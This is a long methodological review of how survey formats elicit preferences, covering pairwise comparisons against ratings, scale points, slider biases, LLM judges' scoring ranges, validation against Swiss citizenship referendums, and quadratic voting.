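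This agreement shows that the choice between Elo and Bradley–Terry matters little, but it is weak evidence that the marks are right, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors. Each category also had its own experts and scoring guide, so a 4 for a landscape means the same as a 4 for a figure painting only if both panels were equally strict. Still, ratings add little work to a survey of comparisons, since they took only about 6% of the experts' time.

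### Judging strength from photographs

Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, checked ratings and comparisons against physical measurements. They photographed 82 men in their underwear, blurred the heads in the photos, and measured the men's grip strength and body size. Then 56 students in a laboratory and 96 online workers judged how strong the men looked. Each judge gave 82 ratings on a seven-point scale and made 82 comparisons, and the researchers varied which format came first.

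The researchers wrote a software package, EloChoice, to score the comparisons. If two images have scores $S_1$ and $S_2$, Elo predicts that the first will win with probability

$$E_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(S_2-S_1)/400}}$$

and the winner then takes $100(1-E)$ points from the loser, where $E$ is the winner's predicted chance. A win between equals is worth 50 points, a win by an image 400 points ahead is worth 9, and an upset by an image 400 points behind is worth 91. This creates a problem in surveys, because the same results in a different order produce different final scores. Clark and colleagues therefore shuffled the order 100 times and averaged the scores. The averages correlated almost perfectly with Bradley–Terry scores.

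| Judgements | Correlation with grip strength | Correlation with body size |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all 56 students | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Comparisons, all 56 students | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons, 28 students | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Comparisons, 14 students | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Ratings, all 96 online workers | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons, all 96 online workers | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Comparisons were slightly more accurate in every case, but differences of 0.04 or 0.05 are close to what chance could produce with 82 photographs. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 in the laboratory and 0.97 online, so they ranked the men in nearly the same order.

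Clark and colleagues suggest that comparisons need only half as many participants as ratings, because 28 students' comparisons did as well as 56 students' ratings. This may simply be because each comparison involves two images. When 28 students made 82 comparisons each, every image was judged 56 times, as often as when 56 students each rated it once. An appearance in a comparison was therefore about as informative as a rating. However, the result comes from one particular half of the students, and a different half might have done better or worse.

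In the conference poster *Rating or comparing?*, Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026) tested the same scoring method on judgements of how expected an event is, which no instrument can measure. Thirty-six people both rated and compared the outcomes of 58 videos of falling objects, some of which behaved in surprising ways. The two formats were about equally reliable when the researchers used only 25%, 50% or 75% of the participants, although they had predicted that comparisons would do better. Comparisons were only modestly better at separating the surprising videos from the ordinary ones. The claim that comparisons need half as many people may therefore not hold for other kinds of judgement.

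### Gestures that look human

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) found that comparisons had a larger advantage in reliability over ratings. In the study, 100 online participants watched videos of a talking avatar whose gestures came from three versions of a machine-learning model. They judged how human-like the movements were in ten pairs of videos, both by rating each video from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better one or calling them equal. Some started with ratings and others with comparisons.

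The average answer of twelve people had a reliability of 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. By the formula for panels of experts, the average of about 25 raters would be as reliable as that of twelve people making comparisons. Single answers were much less reliable, with a kappa of 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings.

Part of the gap comes from differences in how people use the scale. The reliability figures measure absolute agreement, so a lenient participant and a strict one count as disagreeing even if their ratings put the videos in the same order. Standardising each person's ratings would remove some of that disagreement.

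The two formats' rankings of the videos had a Kendall correlation of only 0.46, so about 73% of pairs were in the same order. The disagreement may not reflect a change in people's opinions, because each video was compared only with another version of the same sentence, and the win rates therefore could not rank videos across sentences, as ratings can. Both formats gave the same result on the researchers' main question, which was how the versions of the model differed in quality.

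### Seeing two items without choosing between them

A comparison differs from a rating in two ways: people see two items together, and they choose between them instead of scoring each one. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated these differences. Professional translators judged machine translations from Chinese to English and from English to German using three methods. In the standard method, they marked errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the number and severity of the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only said whether one of the two was better or much better, or whether they were about the same. The same three translators judged each translation with all three methods.

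| Task | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose, side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Agreement here is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. Choosing between two translations produced barely more agreement than marking errors in one translation at a time, and the gain was especially small for German. Agreement rose most when translators saw both translations and marked the errors in each.

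Seeing both translations together made the translators more consistent. When the same error appeared in two Chinese–English translations, they marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. A survey might therefore gain some of the benefits of comparison by showing two items together and asking people to rate each.

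The evidence for this is limited. The translators did the one-at-a-time task in 2023 for another project and the other two in 2024, so experience could explain some of the improvement. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the side-by-side methods didn't significantly increase agreement among these experts. The method hardly affected the ranking of whole translation systems. All three tasks gave the same winner in nine of ten pairs of systems, and in the tenth, choosing gave a different result that was not statistically significant. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but this saving doesn't apply when choosing is compared with simple ratings, which are much quicker than marking errors.

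### How long each answer takes

Clark and colleagues write that people compared photographs "2/3 quicker" than they rated them. Comparisons took 0.64 seconds on average and ratings took 1.00 seconds, so comparisons were about 36% shorter. People also had to look at the photographs for two seconds before they could answer. With that time included, comparisons were about 12% shorter.

In the gesture study, participants took 25 seconds on a page with one comparison and 31 seconds on a page with two ratings, so each rating took about 15 seconds, less than a comparison. Participants could play both videos at once when comparing but not when rating.

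The assessors of web pages took a median of 2.9 seconds per comparison and 6.3 seconds per rating. Comparisons were faster partly because the preferred page stayed on the screen for the next question, so assessors had only one new page to read. Even when a page appeared for the first time, a comparison took 3.9 seconds. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparisons were not significantly faster than ratings for its eight participants, who spent much of their time reading the captions. Keeping one item on the screen might save time with long texts such as chatbot answers, which take far longer to read than to judge.

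### Whether the ranking fits the person

Only two of these studies checked the answers against a person's own opinion. In Checco and Demartini's experiment, workers most often chose the ranking from their comparisons as the best match for their taste. They also scored each ranking out of five, and the averages were 4.30 for comparisons, 3.89 for stars and 3.74 for free numbers, so most workers found the ranking from stars fairly good too.

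In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (2026), eight experts both scored images and compared them directly. The rankings from an expert's scores matched that expert's own comparisons poorly. This seems to contradict the four-format experiment, where slider scores were the best predictor of a person's choices. The results may differ because the benchmark's pairs were harder to judge. It asks people to choose between images of similar subjects, while the four-format experiment drew pairs at random from 100 items, so many of its choices were probably easy.

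### How far the results conflict with the four-format experiment

| Outcome | Comparisons ahead | Little difference | Ratings ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | Chinese paintings, gestures, web pages | Choosing between translations | – |
| Stability with fewer people | Chinese paintings, strength | Falling objects | – |
| Match with physical measurements | Strength, slightly | – | – |
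| Time per answer | Strength, web pages | Captions | Gestures |
| Total time | – | – | Chinese paintings, ten paintings |
| Fit with the person's own view | Ten paintings, matched images | – | – |

None of the larger studies included a slider or a binary rating, so they can't test whether sliders are best for individuals or binary ratings are good for groups. They can be checked only against the results for Likert ratings and comparisons. Sengupta and colleagues found these two formats about equal for individuals after 80 questions in each. The ten-painting study doesn't contradict that, because its workers compared every pair.

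Sengupta and colleagues found that comparisons predicted group judgements worse than Likert ratings did, but in Clark and colleagues' study of strength, comparisons did at least as well as ratings. Each item appeared in about 74 comparisons in the smallest of the four-format surveys by Sengupta and colleagues, and in 112 in the strength study. Even when Clark and colleagues used only 14 students, with 28 appearances per image, the comparisons were nearly as accurate as all 56 students' ratings. A shortage of comparisons is therefore unlikely to explain the poor group result that Sengupta and colleagues found.

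The Borda scoring is a more likely explanation. In the strength study, every image appeared equally often, and Elo took account of how highly rated each image's opponents were. The strength study isn't conclusive, because people agree closely about who looks strong and the researchers checked the scores against physical measurements, not held-out choices. But it shows that a survey of about this size can produce a good group ranking from comparisons.

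## How many points a rating scale should have

The larger matched experiments didn't include sliders or yes/no ratings, but survey researchers have tested both by showing people one item at a time and changing only the scale. Their results help explain why sliders best predicted individuals' judgements in the four-format experiment. People answer the same question about the same item whether they use a slider or a five-point scale, so the slider's lead should come mainly from its finer steps.

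### How much detail survives a person's own errors

Suppose someone's settled opinions of a set of films average 50 on a 100-point slider, with a standard deviation of 20, and each rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the person rated all the films again a month later, the two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.8, and about a third of the films would move by more than 14 points.

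When opinions and errors both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations $s$ and $e$, the information that one answer provides about the settled opinion is

$$I=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s^2}{e^2}\right)$$

With $s=20$ and $e=10$, this is 1.16 bits, far below the slider's theoretical maximum of 6.6.

On a seven-point scale, each point covers about 14 slider positions. Rounding to steps of width $w$ adds an error of about $w/\sqrt{12}$, or 4 positions here. The squares of independent errors add up, so the total error rises only from 10 to 10.8. The table extends this calculation to other scales. The calculation doesn't come from any of the studies below.

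| Scale | Slider positions per point | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 1 | 1.16 bits |
| Seven points | 14 | 1.05 bits |
| Five points | 20 | 0.96 bits |
| Yes/no, switching at 50 | 50 | 0.54 bits |

The seven-point scale keeps 90% of the slider's information. A more consistent person would lose more by rounding to seven points. If their own error were only 3 slider positions, rounding would raise the total error to about 5.

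Rounding matters even less for a group's average. If people's opinions of one film also have a standard deviation of 20, a seven-point survey needs only about 3% more answers than a slider survey to estimate the average equally well. This assumes that people's rounding errors cancel out, which may not happen if opinions cluster. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, give an example in which half of the true scores are 30 and half are 60, for an average of 45. If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the estimated average is 50 with two options and 33 with three, so the extra option makes the estimate worse. In their simulations, though, more options usually reduced the error.

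### Consistency from 2 to 101 points

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person judged five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 points, and on the eleventh people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them answered everything again.

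The table shows six of the eleven scales. Retest reliability is the correlation between the first and second answers. Validity is the correlation between a person's total for the five aspects and a separate overall rating. The last two columns show how people rated each scale out of 100.

| Points | Retest reliability | Validity | Quick to use | Expresses feelings adequately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
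| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Preston and Colman found that reliability peaked at 0.94 for scales with eight and nine points, significantly above the 0.90 for 101 points. None of the differences in validity was significant. They recommend seven, nine or ten points.

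This is good evidence against very short scales but only indirect evidence about sliders. People wrote their 101-point answers as numbers, which tend to be round, and someone who uses only multiples of ten is in effect using an eleven-point scale. The validity test also gave the two-point scale an advantage, because it used the total of five yes/no answers, which has six levels. Each person rated only one shop or restaurant, so the correlations measure how well a scale separates satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones. They don't measure how well it separates the items one person likes from those the same person likes less, which is what predicting an individual's choices requires.

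The number of points can also change the average rating, but this effect is easy to misjudge when converting between scales. Aniceto, Gena and Vernero (2023), in *The influence of user personality and rating scale features on rating behaviour*, had different people rate the same ten images on three, five or nine points, and found higher ratings on three points than on five. However, they converted the three-point ratings by multiplying them by 1.667, which turns the lowest possible rating into 1.67 instead of 1. If the conversion matches the lowest and highest ratings on each scale, the averages are about 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 for three, five and nine points, so ratings are lower on three points than on five.

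### Bits per rating and bits per second

*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) measured how much film ratings reveal about preferences. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the study used pairs of ratings that the same person had given the same film at different times. If the two ratings are related only through the person's preference, then by the data processing inequality, the first can't reveal more about the second than it does about the preference. The information the two ratings share is therefore a lower bound on how much one rating reveals about the preference. The method assumes that tastes stay the same and that people don't remember their first answer, since memory would make the ratings look more informative than they are.

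The researchers applied this to data from an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues. A rating carried at least 0.423 bits of information on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. Yes/no ratings carried about half as much information as six-point ratings, roughly the same ratio as in the worked example. Ten-point ratings carried no more than six-point ratings.

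Short scales are quicker to use, so Kluver and colleagues also estimated how much information ratings provide per second. They estimated 0.108 bits for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale, so the speed of a yes/no rating doesn't make up for its lack of detail. This estimate combines ratings from one experiment with timings from another. The researchers hadn't yet tested this directly by randomly assigning people to different scales and having them rate the same items twice.

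They also used Jester, a set of joke ratings, to test how the scale affects a recommender's predictions. Of the five input scales they tried, from 2 to 100 points, the ten-point scale gave the most informative predictions. Jester's users had rated on a nearly continuous scale, so the shorter scales were presumably rounded versions of the same answers. Rounding can't add information, so the predictions more likely became less informative beyond ten points because of how the prediction method handled fine scores than because those scores lacked detail.

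The timings come from *Rating* (Sparling and Sen, 2011), in which 348 people rated films and product reviews online. Each person used four kinds of scale, including the three below. The share rated is the percentage of items shown that people chose to rate.

| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per review | Share rated | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 3.9 | 15.5 | 74% | 3.5 |
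| Five stars | 4.1 | 16.4 | 70% | 4.2 |
| 100-point slider | 5.1 | 17.1 | 68% | 2.6 |

People took 25% longer to rate films with a slider than with stars, but only 4% longer to rate reviews, because they spent most of that time reading. A slider should therefore add little time when people rate long chatbot answers. A test of how quickly people responded to a second task did not show that sliders required more concentration than stars, but 57% of people disliked the slider.

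### Errors that come from the slider itself

In *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, Brucks and Levav (2025) found that people who drag a slider give answers closer to its starting point than people who click buttons. The ten experiments involved nearly 23,000 people, according to *Clicks, Drags, and Whips*, a Stanford article about the research (Blumberg, 2025). For the statement "I am bossy", on a scale from 1 to 8, the average was 3.77 with a slider and 4.02 with buttons. When the slider's handle started on the right, answers moved towards the right. Brucks and Levav think this happens because people form their opinion while dragging and pay attention to each option they pass. Some people who already wanted an extreme answer swept the handle straight to the end.

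An effect of this size matters when a company compares its average score with a target, or with scores from another format. It matters less for predicting which of two items someone prefers. If the slider handle starts in the same place every time and pulls every answer towards that point by the same proportion, the order of the items stays the same. Moving the starting point at random between questions would remove the bias from the average but add noise to each person's ranking of the items.

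The effect of a slider's starting value also depends on how many points the slider has. *Where Should I Start?*, a study of web surveys, found no consistent effect with 7 or 21 points. When the slider showed no handle until the person clicked on the line, few answers were missing with 7 or 21 points, but more were missing with 101.

If a slider shows its handle at 50 from the start, a person who skips the question looks the same as one who chose 50. Software can require people to move the handle, but then those who agree with the starting position may leave the question blank. This may have happened in a customer survey described in Quirk's, a market research magazine, where more answers were missing when the handle started in the middle or on the right. Satisfied customers may have seen the handle on the right and moved on. A recommender that collected ratings this way would then be missing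 ratings of items those people liked.

People also favour round numbers. *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* (Simas, 2024) used a YouGov experiment that randomly assigned people to answer 15 questions from 0 to 100 with a slider or by typing a number. Slider users gave 11.1 different answers on average, compared with 8.0 for those who typed. Slider users also gave higher answers overall and were significantly more accurate on six of nine questions about what share of a political group supports a policy, so the slider's extra detail was partly real. However, only 60% of slider users passed an attention check that told them not to move the handle, while 90% of those who typed passed an equivalent check. The slider figure rises to 78% if answers of zero count as passes.

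Showing the number while people drag brings some of the rounding back, according to two surveys of students in Trento with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021). The numbers had less effect on rounding among students on smartphones, but the handle's starting position affected these students more. In an experiment on computers, tablets and phones, sliders produced lower averages and more missing answers than buttons (Toepoel and Funke, 2018, *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons*). In an earlier experiment, people responded much more slowly with sliders, and their odds of abandoning the survey were 6.9 times as high (Funke, Reips and Thomas, 2011, *Sliders for the smart*). These problems were worst among people with less education. The two newest experiments found little difference in response time, so sliders may have become easier to use, although these experiments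 compared sliders with different alternatives.

Much of the trouble with sliders seems to come from dragging. Survey researchers distinguish sliders from visual analogue scales, which are blank lines that people click. Funke (2016), in *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales*, argues that the two are often confused even though they perform quite differently. Funke and Reips (2012), in *Why Semantic Differentials in Web-Based Research*, compared a clickable line of 250 positions with a five-point scale. People using the line adjusted their answers more often to make them precise, but they took no longer and left no more questions blank than people using the five-point scale.

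### People and AI judges on three ranges

Developers now often ask language models to score answers, so it is useful to know which scale makes the models agree best with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, covering tasks such as judging summaries, toxic language and chatbot answers. The students used the three scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions.

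The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when some are stricter than others. The second column below shows the correlation for the average score of all twelve students. The third converts it to the correlation for a single student's scores, using the panel formula from the previous section.

| Range | Students' average | One student | Students and models, all items | Students and models, chatbot answers |
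|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best range for agreement between people and models, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and 0–10 gave the highest agreement for the 25 chatbot answers. Human agreement was low on 0–10 almost entirely because of the six men, whose agreement fell to 0.836 from about 0.90 on the other ranges, while the women's stayed at 0.932. With so few men, one or two who used that range differently could have caused the drop.

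The study also can't show how many points a scale needs, because the raters could use fractions on every range. A score of 3.7 out of 5 is as precise as 74 out of 100. The study compares how people and models use different ranges of numbers, and it found no steady gain or loss from a wider range. The researchers checked whether each model gave an item equivalent scores on all three ranges. Agreement averaged about 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers. They don't report the same check for the students, so the human figures measure how much people agreed with one another, not how consistent each person was.

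### Whether the slider deserves first place for individuals

A slider's finer steps capture real differences in a person's judgements when the person's own error is no larger than the steps of the scale the slider replaces. For the worked example, the next table shows how well each scale predicts which of two films the person prefers. It counts ties as coin flips and assumes the person makes the held-out choices without error.

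| Scale | Test error if answers vary by 10 | Test error if answers vary by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 15% | 25% |
| Ten points | 16% | 25% |
| Seven points | 17% | 26% |
| Five points | 19% | 27% |
| Yes/no | 28% | 33% |

The slider ranks first in both columns, tied with the ten-point scale in the second, but most of the improvement comes from replacing yes/no with a five-point scale. Similarly, Kluver and colleagues found that six-point ratings carried about twice as much information as two-point ratings. The evidence therefore strongly supports the slider's lead over yes/no ratings for individuals. Its lead over a five-point scale is plausible but should be only a few percentage points, and the extra time sliders took in the four-format experiment could cancel that advantage.

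*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) most directly tests whether a slider works better than a seven-point scale. For each of 100 product reviews, ten online workers rated how positive the review was on a seven-point scale, a slider and a clickable line. The researchers compared these scores with a ranking built from a separate task, in which people repeatedly picked the most and least positive of four reviews. With one answer per review, the slider matched this ranking noticeably better than the other two formats. With all ten answers averaged, the slider and the seven-point scale predicted the reviewers' own star ratings equally well, each with a correlation of 0.881. The slider was also the quickest format.

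This resembles the pattern in the four-format experiment, where a slider's detail helped predict one person's judgements but helped little with a group's. But the workers were judging how a reviewer felt rather than what they themselves liked, and their single answers came from different people. None of these studies reports how much one person's slider scores change when they rate a varied set of items a second time, which is the figure needed to choose between the two columns of the table. A developer could measure this by having people rate a few dozen items twice. If their scores typically move by 20 points or more, a ten-point scale with buttons would predict their choices about as well as a slider and would have no handle to bias the answers.

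## Tests of survey formats against real choices and votes

Most of the experiments so far checked one survey answer against another. Sengupta and colleagues, for instance, used workers' other answers to predict comparisons they made in the same survey. People may want to seem tolerant or tasteful when answering both kinds of question, and neither answer has consequences for them. A format can therefore do well in these tests because it picks up people's habits in surveys, even if those habits don't affect what they buy or how they vote.

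Suppose survey answers vary for three reasons: real preferences (with a variance of 1), survey habits that affect a person's answer to an item the same way each time (0.5), and random error (0.5). If people answer the same question twice, their two answers then correlate at 0.75. In another format, habits have a variance of 0.8 and random error 0.2, so the correlation rises to 0.90. But if behaviour depends on real preferences plus its own random variation (0.5), answers in both formats correlate with behaviour at 0.58.

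A stronger test needs a choice with consequences. For example, researchers could give people $100 to spend on one of five bags and let them keep the bag and the change. Researchers also need to know what information people had about the options, as Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) point out in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. If shoppers saw a discount that the survey left out, a wrong prediction is weak evidence against the survey's format.

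### Combining several kinds of question

Marketing researchers scored question formats on both individuals and groups 25 years before the four-format experiment. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (Huber, Wittink and colleagues, 1993) compared ways of predicting choices in a large national study. It used three kinds of question, which can be illustrated with refrigerators. In self-explicated questions, people state how much they like each feature and how much it matters to them. In full-profile questions, they judge complete descriptions of refrigerators, and a model estimates how much each feature contributed. In graded comparisons, they indicate how strongly they prefer one refrigerator to another. Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) starts with the self-explicated answers and refines them with graded comparisons.

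For individuals, the measure was the hit rate, the share of choices that a method predicted correctly. For groups, it was the average error in each option's predicted share of choices. To predict shares, the researchers used a logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

If someone's scores for three refrigerators are 2, 1 and 0, their chances of choosing each one are 67%, 24% and 9%. Averaging these chances over everyone gives each refrigerator's predicted share.

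A method can accurately predict the share of people who choose each option while poorly predicting what each person chooses. If the real shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the predicted ones are 45%, 35% and 20%, the average error is 3.3 percentage points. Randomly shuffling the predictions among the respondents would leave that error unchanged, but only about 37% of individual predictions would be right, barely better than guessing.

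Combinations of tasks consistently predicted choices better than single tasks, and the most accurate method used all three. Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) outperformed full-profile questions when people answered the full-profile questions without a warm-up. The difference disappeared when the researchers added the self-explicated answers to the full-profile data. ACA's advantage therefore seems to have come from the extra information in those answers, not from asking for comparisons.

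Huber and colleagues suggest that each task captures a different aspect of how people choose. A simpler explanation is that more answers contain less random error. If two tasks have the same error variance $e^2$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\frac{e^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging answers from two formats halves the error variance if their errors are unrelated, and removes a quarter of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Repeating a single task would have some of the same benefit, so the fair comparison is between a combination of formats and one longer task. Adding full-profile answers to self-explicated ones has sometimes failed to improve predictions of choices. Zhao and colleagues combined formats in PPAINT for a different reason, using ratings to give the comparisons a scale.

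The choices in this study came from a validation task, not from purchases, so the results are still about one survey task predicting another.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. This gave Hainmueller and colleagues a rare benchmark, because they knew what voters had read about thousands of applicants and how each vote turned out.

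In 2014, the researchers surveyed a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. They analysed only the responses of people aged 30 or over who reported voting in such referendums. Each person completed ten tasks about invented applicants, who varied in seven attributes, including country of origin, education and years in Switzerland. Some people saw one applicant per screen and others saw two, described either in a paragraph or in a table like a CV. Four of the five formats used binary ratings, with people accepting or rejecting every applicant. The fifth used pairwise comparisons, so people had to choose one of two applicants.

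The researchers then compared how much each attribute affected rejections in the survey and in the referendums. The largest effect in the referendums was for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, whose rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher than those of otherwise similar Dutch applicants. The errors in the table below are in percentage points and cover 21 such effects. The last column gives the correlation between the rejection rates predicted from each survey and the actual share of votes against each applicant. Fitting the same attributes directly to the referendum results gives a correlation of 0.58, which is roughly the highest a survey could be expected to reach.

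| Format | Average error | Largest error | Correlation with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a paragraph, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
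| Two applicants in a table, choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

The best format was a binary rating of two applicants shown together. Side-by-side marking also worked best for the translators in Song and colleagues' study. Formats that showed one applicant at a time greatly underestimated the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants.

Hainmueller and colleagues think that people paid more attention when they saw two applicants. When people saw one applicant at a time in a paragraph, 72% accepted everyone, compared with 56% when they saw two applicants in a table. An applicant's origin can't affect the answers of people who accept everyone. If the remaining people were equally prejudiced in both formats, the measured penalty for an applicant's origin would be about 36% smaller with one applicant in a paragraph than with two in a table.

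However, people who saw two applicants on each of ten screens judged 20 applicants instead of ten. Someone who accepted the first ten might have rejected the eleventh, so fewer people would accept everyone even if they paid the same attention. The researchers also cite the fact that these people spent 60% more time on the tasks, but that is about 20% less time per applicant. The extra judgements made the estimates more precise, but precision can't explain why the origin penalty was far too small in both formats with one applicant. Differences in attention might explain it, or people may notice origin more when a Dutch and a Turkish applicant appear together.

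### Accepting both or choosing one

The first and third rows of the table give the study's closest test of question format alone, because both groups saw two applicants in the same kind of table and only the question differed. Binary ratings had half the average error of comparisons and a higher correlation with the real votes, which agrees with the four-format experiment's result for groups.

But voters in the referendums also made binary judgements, which gave binary ratings the kind of advantage that comparisons had in the four-format experiment. The Swiss results show that binary ratings are better at predicting a yes/no vote, but they might not be better at predicting an election between two candidates.

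The comparisons' largest error was to overestimate the benefit of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. The forced choice may explain this, because a person who would accept both applicants still has to reject one and may use years of residence to break the tie. In a referendum, the same person could vote yes to both, and the difference in residence would have no effect.

None of the formats predicted the overall rejection rate well. The best one implied that about 21% of the real applicants would fail, but 37% did. People may have had a lower threshold for saying yes in a survey than in a polling booth. If everyone's threshold falls by a similar amount, a survey can still identify the least popular applicants, even though it overstates support for all of them.

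Changing who answered mattered about as much as changing the format. When the researchers gave the forced choice to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average error rose from 4 points to 7. These participants penalised German and Austrian applicants but not Turkish and Yugoslavian ones. A better question format would not have made their opinions representative of the voters'. The main sample may also have differed from the original voters, since it was surveyed more than ten years later, although other surveys suggest that attitudes to immigration in these municipalities had stayed fairly stable.

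### A budget of increasingly expensive votes

Likert ratings let people call every issue very important. Quadratic voting gives them a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against each issue. Casting $v$ votes on one issue costs $v^2$ credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more.

Suppose someone cares about three issues with strengths $w$ of 3, 2 and 1, and wants the largest possible total of strength times votes. They should keep buying votes on each issue until the last credit they spend is equally worthwhile everywhere. This gives

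$$v_i = \frac{w_i}{2\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the value of one more credit. With 100 credits, the best whole numbers of votes are 8, 5 and 3, roughly in proportion to the strengths, at a cost of 98 credits. If every vote cost the same, the person would do best to spend everything on the first issue, and the votes would not show how the other two compare.

Quadratic votes show how strongly someone holds an opinion only relative to their other opinions. Because everyone has the same budget, someone with strengths of 6, 4 and 2 would cast the same votes as someone with strengths of 3, 2 and 1. If people spend all their credits, the squares of their votes add up to the same total, so quadratic voting resembles standardising each person's slider ratings, except that it happens while they answer. Standardising afterwards can't separate issues that someone gave the same top rating.

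Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared quadratic voting with Likert ratings in an early study, *Quadratic voting in the wild*. They found some initial evidence that quadratic voting measured the preferences of the most strongly motivated people more clearly, but they judged it by measures such as engagement, not by later behaviour.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021) added a test with money in *I can show what I really like*. In two Mechanical Turk experiments, one about social causes and the other about aspects of watching a video, they randomly assigned people to Likert ratings or quadratic voting. According to Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), the research group's own summary, participants entered a lottery for $35 and decided how much of the prize they would donate to each option if they won. The quadratic votes matched these decisions significantly better than the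 Likert ratings, with a medium to large effect, if people had enough voting credits.

This test favoured quadratic voting in one respect, since dividing a prize among several options is more like spending a budget than rating each option. But that similarity can't fully explain the result. In a third experiment, whose results are preliminary, a budget in which every vote cost the same was even more like the donation task, yet it did not perform significantly differently from Likert ratings. Neither did quadratic prices without a spending limit. The lab concludes that quadratic voting needs both the budget and the rising price. That is a lot to infer from preliminary results, because the experiment could have missed a real but small difference.

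### Donations and letters to senators

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) ran a larger test in *Who cares?*, asking 3,551 American adults about ten policy issues. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point Likert scale, the same scale followed by a question about how important the issue was to them, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Participants then decided whether to give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also reduce a gift to a person who supported immigration but opposed gun control.

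People's quadratic votes had a steeper relationship with their behaviour than their Likert ratings did. The difference was statistically significant for donations, and the slope was at least twice as steep for the four later outcomes. Adding the importance question to the Likert scale made the slope at most 50% steeper for these later outcomes, and none of its gains over the plain scale was statistically significant. But in the later round, the researchers could not rule out that the importance question worked as well as quadratic voting.

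A steeper slope doesn't always mean better predictions. Cavaillé and colleagues converted every scale to a range from 0 to 1 and measured the difference in behaviour between the two ends. People can choose an extreme answer to every question on a Likert scale, but quadratic voting limits them to a fixed budget. With 100 credits for ten issues, the average squared number of votes can't exceed 10, so a typical answer is at most about 3.2 votes from zero on a scale that the researchers cut off at 7. If quadratic votes are half as spread out as Likert ratings, their slope will be twice as steep even when both formats predict behaviour equally well. The researchers also report that noise rose along with the signal, so the ratio between the two stayed fairly stable. Their results are good evidence that quadratic voting distinguishes between people who would give the same Likert rating, but weaker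 evidence that it would reduce test error.

The stakes were also low. About one participant in 100 would win the lottery, so promising to donate $50 cost an average of 50 cents. The winners ended up keeping the full $100, because the researchers found that their funding rules did not allow political donations. Participants didn't know this when they decided, so it shouldn't have affected the results.

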